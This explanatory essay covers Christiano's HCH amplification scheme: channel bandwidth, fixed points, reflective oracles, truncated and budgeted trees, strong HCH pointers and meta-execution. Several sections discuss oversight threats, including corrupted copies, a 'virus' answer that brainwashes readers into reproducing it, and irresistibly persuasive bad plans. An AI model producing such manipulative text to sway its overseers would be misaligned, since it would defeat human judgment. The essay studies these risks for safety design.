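Images test how far explicit steps can go. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters tell a judge what is in a picture. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends that claim by describing lines and angles, and so on down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify the picture by following the same steps in reverse. A commenter under Saunders's post replied that this works only for differences people can describe.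 Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to use both channels. A high-bandwidth tree would work out the rules for a low-bandwidth one and then stop. A corrupted tree could hide an attack in those rules, so the plan depends on the size of the high-bandwidth tree. Perhaps a tree of 10^15 nodes is large enough to write good rules and small enough to avoid corruption, while one of 10^20 nodes is too large to avoid it. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he realised it was meant to use the low-bandwidth channel. He was unsure whether any intermediate bandwidth would be both safe enough and capable enough.

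### The price of a guarded human

Christiano ended his 2016 post by generalizing this trade-off. He wrote that "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system", but the more likely the system is to reflect the human's interests. He was discussing versions of HCH that a prediction or learning algorithm could approximate, and he left open whether a prudent person could have a system that is both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

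If *h* is guarded, Hugh follows rules about which questions to ask and which replies to distrust. Even when asking for the fastest way to make toast, he would also have to ask about the drawbacks of that method. Christiano expects that a tree that follows such rules throughout would have to be larger to perform as well as one that doesn't.

A shorter time limit *t* gives Hugh less time to be persuaded by a bad argument, but also less time to find the flaw in it. A guarded Hugh might ask before he opens each reply whether reading it could lead him into a mistake, and every such check uses up part of his 15 minutes. A shorter limit also means that more copies are needed for the same amount of thinking. The 29 years of thought in Ought's example take about a million nodes at 15 minutes each, but only about 10,500 at a day each, and Saunders points out that the chance of at least one corrupted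 copy grows with their number.

Christiano's remark applies most directly to *ℓ*. With each word the channel removes from a message, testers have fewer possible attacks to rule out, but Hugh also sees less of the sentence he has to translate.

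## Why is the tree infinitely deep, and when does it still give an answer?

The tree is infinitely deep because every node is allowed to ask questions, whatever its level. A tree with a bottom would need a different type of node, a Hugh who isn't allowed to ask.

The *possible tree*, which contains every call that nodes are permitted to make, is infinitely deep. The *realised tree* contains only the calls they make on a given question. For 351 × 5019, the realised tree has five nodes and ends at depth 2. The copy who received 3 × 5019 could have asked for help but didn't need any.

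A low limit on depth would rule out questions that HCH can otherwise answer. Christiano's Arbital account of considered judgment gives a way to find the result of a very long computation. Hugh carries out one step, writes down the new contents of the computer's memory, and asks, "What is the result of the computation from here?" The next copy does the same. A computation of a million steps produces a chain of about a million copies, and the last copy passes its answer back up through the others. If the computation never halts, the chain goes on forever.

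### How the recursion bottoms out

Richard Kennaway raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do the same, and so must the next one. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, nobody uses the machine. Kennaway also wondered how, if the chain did stop at some copy, that copy could act differently from the identical copy above him.

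Vaniver replied that some strategies do fail. A Hugh who passes every question on unchanged builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". But Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split those that are too complicated. The copy at the end of a chain is then the same person as the copy above him but has an easier question.

In Vaniver's example, Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could if he had three smaller results, A, B and C, so he asks a separate copy of himself for each. The copy working on A finds that he needs Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and returns the proof. The copy working on A waits for all his replies, some of which may be disproofs or reports of failure, and then writes his conclusion about A or asks something else.

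We need two facts to say exactly when this process ends. First, the time limit allows a node only finitely many calls. Second, by König's lemma, a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with finitely many children, contains an infinite path. The path starts at the root. Infinitely many nodes lie below the root, but it has only finitely many children, so at least one child must also have infinitely many nodes below it. The path continues to that child, where the same argument applies, and so on without end.

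The realised tree is therefore finite exactly when no chain of calls runs forever. This equivalence depends on the limit on calls per node. If the root could ask infinitely many questions, the first could start a chain of one copy, the second a chain of two, and so on. Every chain would end, but the tree would still be infinite.

If the tree is finite and every copy gives some output in time, the root gets an answer. The copies who asked nothing answer first, then those who were waiting only for them, and so on up to the root. If the tree contains an endless chain of copies, every copy on it, including the root, waits forever.

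Building on Vaniver's reply, Kennaway stated more generally that Hugh should ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own "in some well-ordered sense". In the multiplication example, the first factor can be the size. The root has 351 and asks about 300, 50 and 1, and the copy with 300 asks about 3. Positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever, so every chain of queries must end. A set of queries with no endless chain is called *well-founded*.

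For many questions Hugh has no such measure of size. Passing down a list of earlier questions, as Vaniver suggested, would let Hugh detect a circle, but not an endless chain of different questions. Suppose Hugh is looking for a number with some property, and each copy tests one number and asks the next copy to continue from there. If no number has the property, the search never repeats a question and never ends.

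A limit on message length changes this, because it leaves only finitely many possible questions. An endless chain must then eventually repeat one, but the list of earlier questions may become too long for the message well before that. Christiano's long computations have the same problem. A computation with a gigabyte of memory has at most 2^8,000,000,000 states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has returned to an earlier state and is in a loop. A step counter could detect the loop, but a counter that can reach that number takes up a gigabyte itself, which is the entire file that Christiano allows for a question.

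### Three Hughs and their fixed points

The program for HCH returns no answer if a chain of questions never ends. The equation for HCH is less strict because it requires only a fixed point. There may be one fixed point, many, or no deterministic one.

Take a single yes-or-no question, and let *p* be the probability that the machine replies yes. After consulting it, Hugh answers yes with some probability *f*(*p*). The machine is supposed to imitate Hugh, so the two must agree:

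*f*(*p*) = *p*.

A relaying Hugh puts his own question to the machine and repeats the reply. For him *f*(*p*) = *p* whatever *p* is, so every answer is consistent, whether or not it is true. If the machine answers yes, Hugh answers yes, and the machine has imitated him perfectly. The same holds if it answers no, or answers yes with probability 0.37.

A contrary Hugh gives the opposite of the machine's reply, which he might do just to tell the truth. Suppose someone asks him, "Will you answer no to this question?" If the machine replies yes, he learns that he will answer yes, so the truthful answer is no. If it replies no, the truthful answer is yes, so neither a certain yes nor a certain no is a fixed point. But if the machine replies yes with probability *p*, Hugh answers yes with probability *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, which equals *p* when *p* is 1/2. A machine that answers yes or no at random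 with equal chances therefore imitates him exactly.

With one yes-or-no question, Brouwer's theorem means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. The curve is the graph of *f*, and the diagonal is where *f*(*p*) = *p*. The curve is continuous because Hugh makes a limited number of calls, so a small change in the machine's probabilities changes his own only slightly. With many questions, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube, but some *p* still satisfies *f*(*p*) = *p*.

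If Hugh's behaviour is fixed, the answers to a well-founded set of queries are unique. Suppose two fixed points, *J* and *K*, disagree about a question in the set, and Hugh works on it twice, once with each. If all the replies were the same, he would give the same answer both times, so he must ask a subquery on which *J* and *K* disagree. The first such subquery is the same in both runs, because until then he has seen the same things. The same argument applies to that subquery, so there must be another disagreement below it, and so on forever. But a well-founded set has no endless chain of subqueries, so *J* and *K* can't disagree on any query in the set. For 351 × 5019, the answer has to be 1,761,669 if each copy does his own arithmetic correctly.

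An endless chain can still have only one fixed point. Hugh, when asked for 2 + 2, might ask the machine the same question and then write 4 whatever it replies. The equation's only solution is 4, but the program never returns it, because each Hugh is paused when he asks the machine and never resumes.

In chess, a harmless-looking method can turn Hugh into a relaying Hugh. On Arbital, Christiano warns that someone who explores the game without noticing that positions can repeat may end up with a cycle. Suppose both players can only shuffle their kings back and forth. White wins from this position if he wins from the next, and the next leads back to this one, so "White wins" and "White doesn't win" are both consistent answers. The game is a draw, but a fixed point can assign the cycle any value. Hugh can avoid this by including the moves so far in each question and treating a repeated position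 as a draw.

### The universal answer

In the comments under Christiano's post, cousin_it asked about fixed points worse than mistaking a draw for a win. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into returning the same answer. Or the copies might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof, each because the copies he consulted believed it. Any real system would approximate HCH without simulating all those people, so cousin_it also asked whether the approximation would reach the right fixed point.

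Christiano conceded that when the queries aren't well-founded, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H". He thought that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

He had described the same possibility earlier on Arbital, where he called the answer a virus, *V*. If reading *V* makes him write *V*, then having the oracle answer every question with *V* is a fixed point. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, because he can answer some questions without the oracle and wouldn't answer those with *V*. It also isn't clear that any text has this power over a person.

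A less extreme failure can come from a search method that looks sensible. After looking for the best plan himself, Hugh can ask the machine his original question, "What is the best plan?", and adopt its answer if it beats his own. If he has any chance of finding the best plan himself, that plan becomes the fixed point, since nothing will displace it. Christiano calls this method dangerous. Hugh's judgment decides which plan is better, so the method settles on the plan he finds most convincing. If there is a bad plan with an irresistible argument, the method will settle on that one.

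In a well-founded tree, some copy has to write a harmful text before another copy can read it. A circle of queries removes this requirement, because each copy's text can come from the next copy around the circle. A well-founded tree can still give unsafe answers, since a copy who searches through enough proposals could find a persuasive bad one and send it upward. Christiano's first defence is to examine every step of the reasoning in fine detail. If that can't catch all the plausible failures, he would restrict the process to well-founded queries.

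### Leaving endless calls undefined, or filling them in

One remedy is to take the *least fixed point*, a standard idea from the theory of programming languages. The process starts with no answers, adds those Hugh gives without help, and then repeatedly adds his answers to questions whose subqueries have all been answered. The answer to any question this process never reaches stays undefined.

This matches what the program does. The relaying Hugh and the contrary Hugh get no answer, and neither does the Hugh who asks for 2 + 2 and ignores the reply. Circular calls alone can't produce an answer, which excludes cousin_it's universal answer unless some copy composes it. The disadvantage is that one endless call can stop a huge tree from returning an answer, even if every other question in it has a good one.

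Reflective oracles fill the gaps instead. Ordinary programs can't all predict one another, because a program could predict its own output and then return the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program *M* can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly *M* itself, returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer 1 if the true probability is above *p* and 0 if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

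The contrary Hugh corresponds to a program that queries an oracle on whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always return 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle can answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.

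Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle of this kind exists for all such programs at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a proof that uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to cases where each point has a range of permitted values. The proof needs this extension because the oracle may give either answer when the probability is exactly *p*.

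The oracle isn't unique, however. Consider a program that asks the same question as before but returns the oracle's answer unchanged, as a relaying Hugh would. It can return 1 always, never, or half the time, and the oracle is right in each case. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, similarly, for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that leads the players to it. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle leads both to choose the left and another leads both to choose the right.

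Programs that may never halt leave the oracle even more freedom. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines the oracle so that it divides the probability of never halting between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats the program's probability of returning 1 as some value between 0.3 and 0.5, and always uses the same value. If the program never halts, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The least fixed point gives no answer for a Hugh who just relays his question. A reflective oracle does give one, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it is true.

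The user may not be able to tell which answers the oracle has filled in. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. It also shows that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's probabilities but can't determine when a guess is close enough. So these oracles solve the problem of consistency but not cousin_it's problem.

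Abram Demski, who studies mathematical models of rational agents, thinks an unrestricted reflective oracle is far too powerful to model HCH, because Hugh could ask it for the output of any computation, however long. He instead uses a *bounded* reflective oracle, which limits how long each program runs, as *t* does for Hugh, and how large a tree of calls the program can create. In this model, Hugh is a program that calls only simulations of himself. Conversely, people in HCH could carry out a bounded-oracle program by hand, asking another copy whenever the program calls the oracle.

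Demski built the model to compare HCH with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It works like a market in which many strategies bet on the statements, and no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. A logical inductor provably treats its later probabilities as more reliable than its present ones. HCH has no comparable guarantee. It consists of copies of one person at one moment, so the copies never learn from experience which ways of splitting questions work. Demski calls HCH a "freeze-frame" of the kind of deliberation that a logical inductor carries out over time.

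Demski's comparison suggests a way to judge fixed points by something other than consistency. Perhaps one could prove that HCH deserves trust if Hugh eventually notices and corrects any inconsistency that an efficient bettor could exploit. Demski raised this only as a possibility and didn't know whether the analogy would be useful. A commenter doubted part of his construction, which requires the strategies in the market to consult the market itself. They can't do this if a bounded oracle can answer only questions about programs with smaller oracles.

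### Cutting the tree off

Limiting the size of the tree is also the most direct way to guarantee an answer. *Truncated HCH* stops at a finite depth *d*. With *h*, *t* and *ℓ* held constant, its definition is

HCH^0(*q*) = Hugh's answer to *q* without help,

HCH^*d*(*q*) = Hugh's answer to *q* when he can consult HCH^(*d*−1).

Every chain ends after at most *d* calls, so the realised tree is always finite. The two versions agree on any question whose realised tree in full HCH is no deeper than *d*, provided that knowing about the limit doesn't change Hugh's behaviour. On other questions, the copies at the bottom have to guess the answers to questions they would otherwise have asked.

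The table below compares full and truncated HCH for several kinds of Hugh. In the voting row, Hugh asks the machine his own yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority answer, and the copies' replies vary independently.

| What Hugh does | Fixed points | Answer if endless calls are undefined | Answer when cut off at depth *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays his question | Any answer | None | The bottom copy's guess |
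| Gives the opposite of the reply | Yes with probability 1/2 | None | Switches between yes and no as *d* goes up by one |
| Asks for 2 + 2, then writes 4 anyway | 4 | None | 4 |
| Takes a majority of three replies | Yes with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 | None | Moves towards whichever answer the bottom copies favour |
| Splits 351 × 5019 | 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 if *d* is at least 2 |

The voting Hugh shows that a method can be useless in full HCH and still work in a truncated tree. If the machine replies yes with probability *p*, he answers yes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Suppose the right answer is yes and the copies at the bottom are right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 65% one level up, then 72%, then 80%. If the bottom copies are right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls with each level instead. Which fixed point the sequence approaches depends on whether the bottom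 copies say yes more or less than half the time, which is a small version of the problem cousin_it raised about approximations.

In some cases, extending the tree past a certain depth can't help. Suppose the channel allows 100 million different questions and Hugh's behaviour is fixed. If a question appears twice on one chain, the second copy of Hugh will do exactly what the first did, and the chain will never end. A chain that does end therefore has at most 100 million copies. Cutting the tree off at that depth loses none of the answers that full HCH would give, though nobody could build that tree either.

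### Giving the copies a budget

A limit on depth treats a tree with one long chain more harshly than a broad, shallow tree. A chain of 1,000 copies exceeds a depth limit of ten, while ten subqueries per copy at that depth can use billions of copies. With Ought's cap on the total number of calls, workers can spend them on a tree of either shape. For a task *x* and a limit of *n* calls, Ought writes

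*f*(*x*, *n*) = *H*(*x*, *H*_{limit *n*}),

where *H* is the human worker.

For 351 × 5019, suppose the root has four calls to use. He allows up to three for 300 × 5019, including the call that starts the copy who works it out. That copy makes one call, for 3 × 5019, so only two are used and the root gets the third back. He now has two left, enough for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. If the first copy had needed more help than the root allowed, that copy would have had to do the work himself or report that he couldn't. The root therefore has to judge how difficult each part is before anybody has worked on it.

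The budget is the measure of size that Kennaway was looking for. If each question comes with the number of calls still available, and every call uses up at least one, that number falls at each step down a chain. Even if every Hugh just relays the question, the calls run out and the last copy has to answer by himself, so the queries are well-founded whatever the questions are about.

The drawback is that the answer depends on *n*. Ought would like a guarantee that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality. This is still a goal, because the budget guarantees only that the process stops. If Hugh splits the task badly, a larger budget may produce a larger tree without improving the answer.

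The tree could also end by chance if each call had some probability of failing, leaving the copy who made it to manage without a reply. With many subqueries, that probability has to be high. If each copy tries ten calls, the tree is certain to end only when each call fails at least 90% of the time, so that a copy has on average no more than one child. Drawing a maximum depth at random before the root begins is less drastic, because calls made before that depth can still get replies.

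### Ten levels, ten calls, one day

The tree that cousin_it asked Christiano about has limits on depth, calls and time together. With the root as level 1, the number of people is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1)/9 = 1,111,111,111.

At a day each, that is about three million person-years, or 76,000 people working every day for 40 years. If all ten levels were below the root, the tree would have another ten billion people and the total would be ten times as large.

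Ninety percent of the people are on the lowest level and can't ask anyone for help. The lowest two levels together contain 99%. Hugh, at the top, receives ten replies, each of which took 111,111,111 days of work, or about 304,000 years. If he works for eight hours, he has at most 48 minutes per query to write the question, read the reply and think about it.

Hugh experiences only his own day, but outside the frozen clock, the total time depends on when people ask their questions. The whole tree takes at most ten days if everyone writes all ten questions together and their children work at the same time. But if everyone waits for each reply before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes the full three million years. A version for real workers would therefore have to give up much of Hugh's freedom to choose questions based on earlier answers.

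Three million person-years of work is a weaker argument for Christiano's guess about general relativity than it first appears, because some of that work may be duplicated. Vaniver noted that people on different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times, since it is useful in many places and they don't know about one another. If a billion people at the bottom each spend their morning working out what a derivative is, together they spend more than a million person-years on one idea.

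Extra levels wouldn't remove cousin_it's doubt about learning calculus in a day either, because they add more people without giving anyone more than a day. For Christiano's guess to be right, someone who knows no calculus must be able to ask useful questions about it and use answers he has less than an hour to understand.

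## What does strong HCH add to weak HCH?

In weak HCH, a parent can't ask a copy anything more once he has answered. If the copy spent his day on derivatives and the parent can't follow his explanation, the parent can only start a new copy, who has to begin again. Messages are also too small for some jobs, such as sorting the list of a million items.

Strong HCH is Christiano's name for a version in which copies remain available after they answer. Ought arrives at it by adding features to weak HCH one at a time.

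### Pointers to data

In Ought's notation, the sender makes a pointer by putting square brackets around part of a message. If Hugh writes "What is [300] × [5019]?", the copy who receives it sees "What is #1 × #2?" He can open #1 and find 300, or use #1 in a question of his own without opening it. A pointer doesn't help with numbers this short, but it would if #1 stood for a library.

A pointer can open to a message that contains more pointers, so a one-line message can give Hugh access to any amount of data. The list of a million items might open as "the list with first half #2 and second half #3". To sort it, Hugh asks one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3, and gets back pointers to the sorted halves, #4 and #5. He then asks another copy to merge #4 and #5. That copy compares the first items of the two lists, sets the smaller one aside, and asks another copy to merge what is left. He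 returns "the list with first item #6 and remaining items #7", where #6 points to the smaller item and #7 to the reply he received. After 20 rounds of halving, only single items are left, and the final merge takes a chain of nearly a million copies, none of which has to look at more than two items.

Sorting produces a new list and leaves the unsorted one unchanged, because in both Christiano's design and Ought's a pointer always refers to the same thing. This style, in which a computation never alters existing data, is called functional programming, and Christiano calls his system of nested messages *annotated functional programming*. Ought prefers the functional style because it makes Hugh's job easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If he could change data that copies of him elsewhere in the tree were using, he would also have to know what they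 needed it for.

Pointers also make stored actions more useful. If Hugh chooses his next step without opening #1, the system can reuse that step whatever #1 contains.

### Copies who stay available

Ought separates creating a copy of Hugh from sending the copy a message, while weak HCH does both in a single step. The command "instantiate" gives Hugh a pointer, @1, to a copy who hasn't seen any messages. When Hugh sends a question to @1, he gets a reply and another pointer, @2, to the copy as he is after replying. Hugh can then send a follow-up to @2, which returns another reply and the pointer @3.

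The older pointers still work, so Hugh can return to @1, who has never heard the question, or send @2 a different follow-up. When choosing a car, he could ask @2, the copy who looked into safety, how confident he is, then go back to @2 and ask what would change his mind. Unlike a real expert, the copy who answers the second question doesn't know about the first, so he can't adjust his answer to fit what he said before.

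Follow-ups also help with the multiplication example, where a copy returned 15,075 instead of 15,057 and the root couldn't trace the error. In strong HCH, the root can ask his first child how he got 1,507,500. The child remembers asking another copy for 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros, and he can include a pointer to that copy in his reply. The root can then ask that copy to recheck his multiplication.

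Pointers to copies are also useful in questions. Suppose Hugh knows that one copy, *x*, understands part of a problem he is about to give to another copy, *y*. He can put a pointer to *x* in his question, and *y* can consult *x* directly. In weak HCH, Hugh would have to guess which parts of *x*'s knowledge *y* will need and write them into the question.

A worker can reply with a question. Ought mentions a worker who wants to ask his parent which unit would be most useful. In weak HCH, he would have to use his only output to ask, and the parent would have to start a new copy with a clearer question. In strong HCH, the parent names the unit in a follow-up message and the same copy continues.

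A commenter on Harth's work compared factored cognition to a meeting where people present a report and then leave, so they can't speak up if something they know becomes important later. He thought the mind works more like many small processes that each activate when something relevant comes up. In strong HCH, the copies remain available after they report, but they still speak only when called on, so the copy who read about crash tests won't notice on his own that his parent has misunderstood him.

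Real people can't stand in for such copies exactly, so Ought would use a written page instead. The page records everything the worker saw and did, in order, and a new worker reads it before answering the follow-up. If the follow-up is "How confident are you?", the new worker has to infer the answer from the page.

Ought also describes a "reflect" command, which lets Hugh find out what happened elsewhere in the tree without questioning anyone. It turns the record of the whole tree into data behind a pointer, and Hugh can ask copies to search it for mistakes that nobody could see from a single page. The worker who wanted to know which unit to use could look at the questions above his own. But he and his colleagues would have to examine a huge record in small pieces, which Ought points out may be difficult for the same reasons the original problem was. The tree might therefore need to be good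 at reflecting before reflection could improve it.

### Looking for a fact in a long book

Suppose each message can hold one page, and someone asks why the captain in a 1,000-page novel hides a letter from his crew. On page 412, he hides a letter signed "Finch". On page 90, in a chapter about his childhood, the reader learns that Finch was his brother's nickname. Everyone on the ship believes that the brother is dead.

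The novel doesn't fit in the question, so weak HCH can do this only if every copy has the book on his desk. That makes the book part of *h*, and a different novel would need a different member of the family HCH_{h,t,ℓ}. With the book in the room, the root asks one copy about pages 1 to 500 and another about the rest. They divide their halves in the same way until each page has its own reader. This takes 1,000 copies to read the pages and 999, including the root, to split the work and combine the results.

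The reader of page 412 reports the letter and the signature. The reader of page 90 has no reason to think that a boy's nickname is connected to a letter, so he leaves it out. The root learns that the captain hid a letter signed by someone called Finch, but not who Finch is. He can still ask, "Who is Finch?", and another 1,998 copies will go through the book from the beginning. Weak HCH can find the answer this way, as long as Hugh keeps thinking of the right questions.

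In strong HCH, the question arrives as "Why does the captain hide the letter in #1?", where #1 is a pointer that expands into the two halves of the book, so Hugh's room doesn't have to change for each novel. The readers divide the book up as before, but they remain available, and their reports include pointers to them. When the root wants to know who Finch is, he sends a follow-up down the same tree. The readers answer from memory, and the one who read page 90 recognises the name.

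The root may still wonder whether the letter is really from the brother. He sends the reader of page 412 a pointer to the reader of page 90. The letter mentions a fall from an apple tree, which the reader of page 412 had thought too minor to report. He asks the reader of page 90 whether the boy on that page ever fell out of a tree, and learns that the boy did. Neither reader had reported this, and the root didn't have to know that it mattered.

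In weak HCH, the root could have asked a new copy to compare pages 90 and 412. The page numbers would work as pointers, but only because every copy has the same book. If one copy had written a 1,000-page analysis during the search, no other copy could look anything up in it.

### Where the accounts differ

Ought calls the combination of follow-ups and pointers to copies "internal dialog" and credits it to Christiano's post "Strong HCH". Alignment researcher Rohin Shah and Harth describe the strong version's features somewhat differently, Shah in a comparison of several related schemes and Harth at the end of his analysis of HCH.

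| Account | Follow-up messages | Pointers to copies | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Yes | Yes | Not part of internal dialog |
| Zhu | Yes, as direct communication | No mention | Yes, and copies can read it and write to it |
| Shah | Yes, as a dialogue with subagents | Yes | No mention |
| Harth | Yes, because each node keeps the IDs of those below it | Yes | No mention |

The table has no column for pointers to data because it isn't clear that they belong to strong HCH. Ought introduces them earlier, as a separate feature, and Christiano lists annotated functional programming and strong HCH as separate ingredients of a larger scheme. So a scheme could in principle allow follow-ups but be unable to handle a long list because it lacks pointers to data. Christiano assumed pointers in his guess about general relativity, but didn't specify whether they would refer to data or to copies.

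The most important difference is in memory. In Zhu's account, all copies can write to a shared external memory. He compares the copies to ants in a colony, working for a larger system that holds the knowledge. He therefore hoped that strong HCH could design a rocket, though he was still "somewhat confused" about the details. If copies can overwrite this memory, a note on derivatives may have changed since Hugh last read it, and he may not know who changed it or why.

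Christiano argues against changeable data because every program that uses it has its own conventions about who may change what, and when. The copies would need to know these conventions from the start. With fixed data, they only need to understand what makes an answer accurate and helpful, which people already do.

The two designs may be more similar than they look. Suppose each copy receives a pointer to the current version of a library and returns a pointer to a new version along with his reply. The library then grows as the work proceeds, although no version changes. Ought suggests the same technique for simulating an agent with a memory. The designs still differ in who controls the changes, because a parent who distrusts a new version can discard it and continue with the old one, whereas a copy who writes to a shared memory affects everyone who reads it afterwards.

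Ought doesn't object to overwriting in itself, and its taxonomy includes schemes in which workers edit or delete parts of a page. In one scheme, every page stays open for improvement after its answer has gone out. If someone later corrects the answer, the system marks the parent's page as stale, and another worker revises it. These schemes reduce the damage that one bad answer can do, but a worker who sees only the latest version of a page doesn't know what earlier workers considered and deleted.

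Zhu also imagines a different worker at each node. He thinks people shouldn't picture humans there, but corrigible AI assistants.

### Is this a wider channel or a new kind of node?

Pointers to data could count as a change to *ℓ*, with an extra rule that lets Hugh open them. Follow-ups are harder to treat this way because Harth's node ends with its output, leaving nobody to receive another message.

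A node in strong HCH needs a state. Let *s* stand for everything a copy has seen and thought so far, and let *m* be a new message. Leaving out the other copies he may consult, we can write

*h*_{t,ℓ}(*s*, *m*) = (*a*, *s*′),

where *a* is his reply and *s*′ is his state after giving it. In the safety example, @2 refers to the *s*′ that the first question produced. Weak HCH is the special case in which *s* is always the state of a fresh copy and nobody keeps *s*′.

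With pointers to data, weak HCH can come close to this. Hugh sends his follow-up to a new copy, along with a pointer to a full record of the earlier exchange. Ought uses essentially this method with real workers. The new copy lacks only what the first copy thought but didn't write down, which may matter a great deal if the first copy had developed a feeling for the subject.

The accounts of strong HCH don't specify what happens to the time limit. If *t* limits a copy's total working time, a copy who uses 14 of his 15 minutes on the first answer has one minute left for all follow-ups. If he gets a new 15 minutes with each message, Hugh could keep him working for years. A copy who can think for years no longer needs to divide the problem, so the choice of time limit affects whether strong HCH is still a form of factored cognition.

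Harth worried about a similar problem in iterated amplification. Once the model is more capable than the human, the human could keep sending messages to the same copy of it until the problem was solved. The next model would learn to imitate this, and nobody would split problems any more. A model with a long time to think would then oversee a successor with less time. Harth thought this might also work, but it would lose the division into small tasks that was supposed to make the scheme safe. Designers could tell the human not to work this way, but then the follow-ups would trade some security for capability rather than simply improve the scheme.

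Harth gave a slightly different reason for concentrating on the weak version in his own analysis, which has to do with what counts as solving a subproblem. In his view, a good subproblem hides complexity. The work behind it may be long, but the solution is short, and the parent can use it without knowing how the copy found it. Weak HCH forces Hugh to look for such subproblems, since he gets only the answer. With follow-ups, he can hand over a vague piece of the problem and keep discussing the replies, which may make progress without solving any particular subproblem.

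Harth later said that not focusing more on strong HCH was one of his mistakes. But he thought strong HCH would solve only one of the problems he had found with HCH, namely that a copy can lack context that someone else in the tree has.

### What people mean by "HCH"

The name "HCH" is ambiguous because Christiano changed how he used it. Zhu reports that by 2018 Christiano meant strong HCH whenever he wrote "HCH", while most other people still meant weak HCH. A critic who argues that HCH can't work because copies never get to clarify anything may therefore be right about weak HCH but wrong about strong HCH. Harth tested his own conclusions against strong HCH for this reason.

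Another confusion is about the shape of the tree. Shah at first wrote that weak HCH was a single chain, in which each human consults one copy, and that only strong HCH branched. A reader questioned this because in Vaniver's example under Christiano's post, Hugh asks separately about A, B and C. A chain could compute a factorial, because 5! is 5 × 4!, 4! is 4 × 3!, and so on. But it seemed a strange way to decide whether to have laser eye surgery, where the natural approach is to ask separately about the risks, costs and benefits.

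Shah first replied that Christiano and Vaniver must have been discussing strong HCH. The reader then pointed out that Zhu describes weak HCH as an infinite tree of humans in boxes. Shah checked this description and Christiano's post on strong HCH, and withdrew his claim because both versions branch.

### Meta-execution

Christiano describes his scheme *meta-execution* as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection. Because of the indirection, Hugh receives something like "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving #2?", where #2 is a pointer to the user's question. Hugh can open a pointer, create another copy, send a message to a copy, or reply.

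In Ought's example, the hidden question expands to "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Word #2 expands to a first letter and the remaining letters, and the first letter is "R". A group of copies can therefore work out what to do about a sentence that none of them has read in full.

The system can read the result in equally small pieces. It asks for the first character of the agent's output, then for that character's code number, which it can find by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. A capital Y has the code 89, which takes seven even-or-odd answers to determine by repeated halving. Every look and every message uses one operation from a fixed allowance, such as a billion, so handling a sentence this way uses many operations.

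In ordinary HCH, Hugh looks at his page and decides what to do next, whereas in meta-execution a separate tree of copies makes each such decision. Ought hopes this will protect Hugh from messages that would make him malfunction if he read them in full, because the copies can analyse such a message piece by piece. Dai's objection to narrow channels also applies here.

Donovan, in *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, asked what the extra level contributes. He supposed that without it the tree would begin with the specific question someone wants answered rather than the general question of what an agent should do. He guessed that strong HCH and annotated functional programming mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. That fits Ought's explanation, but the two benefits overlap. Indirection can protect Hugh only if the dangerous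 text stays behind a pointer, and pointers are also what let him sort a million items.

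## How much more can strong HCH compute?

Pointers let Hugh sort a list that is too long for any message. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory an algorithm needs to solve them, can measure how much more pointers let HCH compute in general. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) first applied it to an alignment proposal in *AI safety via debate*, replacing the human judge of a debate with an algorithm. Hubinger (2020) did the same for HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*.

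The method treats HCH as a model of computation. It replaces Hugh with perfect copies of an algorithm *H*, one at every node. *H* can be any polynomial-time algorithm, which limits its steps to some fixed power of *n*, the length of the original question. HCH *accesses* a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, some choice of *H* makes the tree answer every instance correctly.

Only *H*'s own steps count towards its limit. This confused some of Hubinger's readers, because *H* seems to get exponential amounts of work done in polynomial time. *H* uses steps to write each question and read each reply, but its clock is frozen while the work in between is done.

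### Four classes of problem

The classes contain yes-or-no problems, and they differ in what an ordinary computer may use to solve them.

| Class | What the computer may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A polynomial number of steps | Is 351 × 5019 equal to 1,761,669? |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory, for any length of time | Can Black force a win at Go on a large board, with a limit on the number of turns? |
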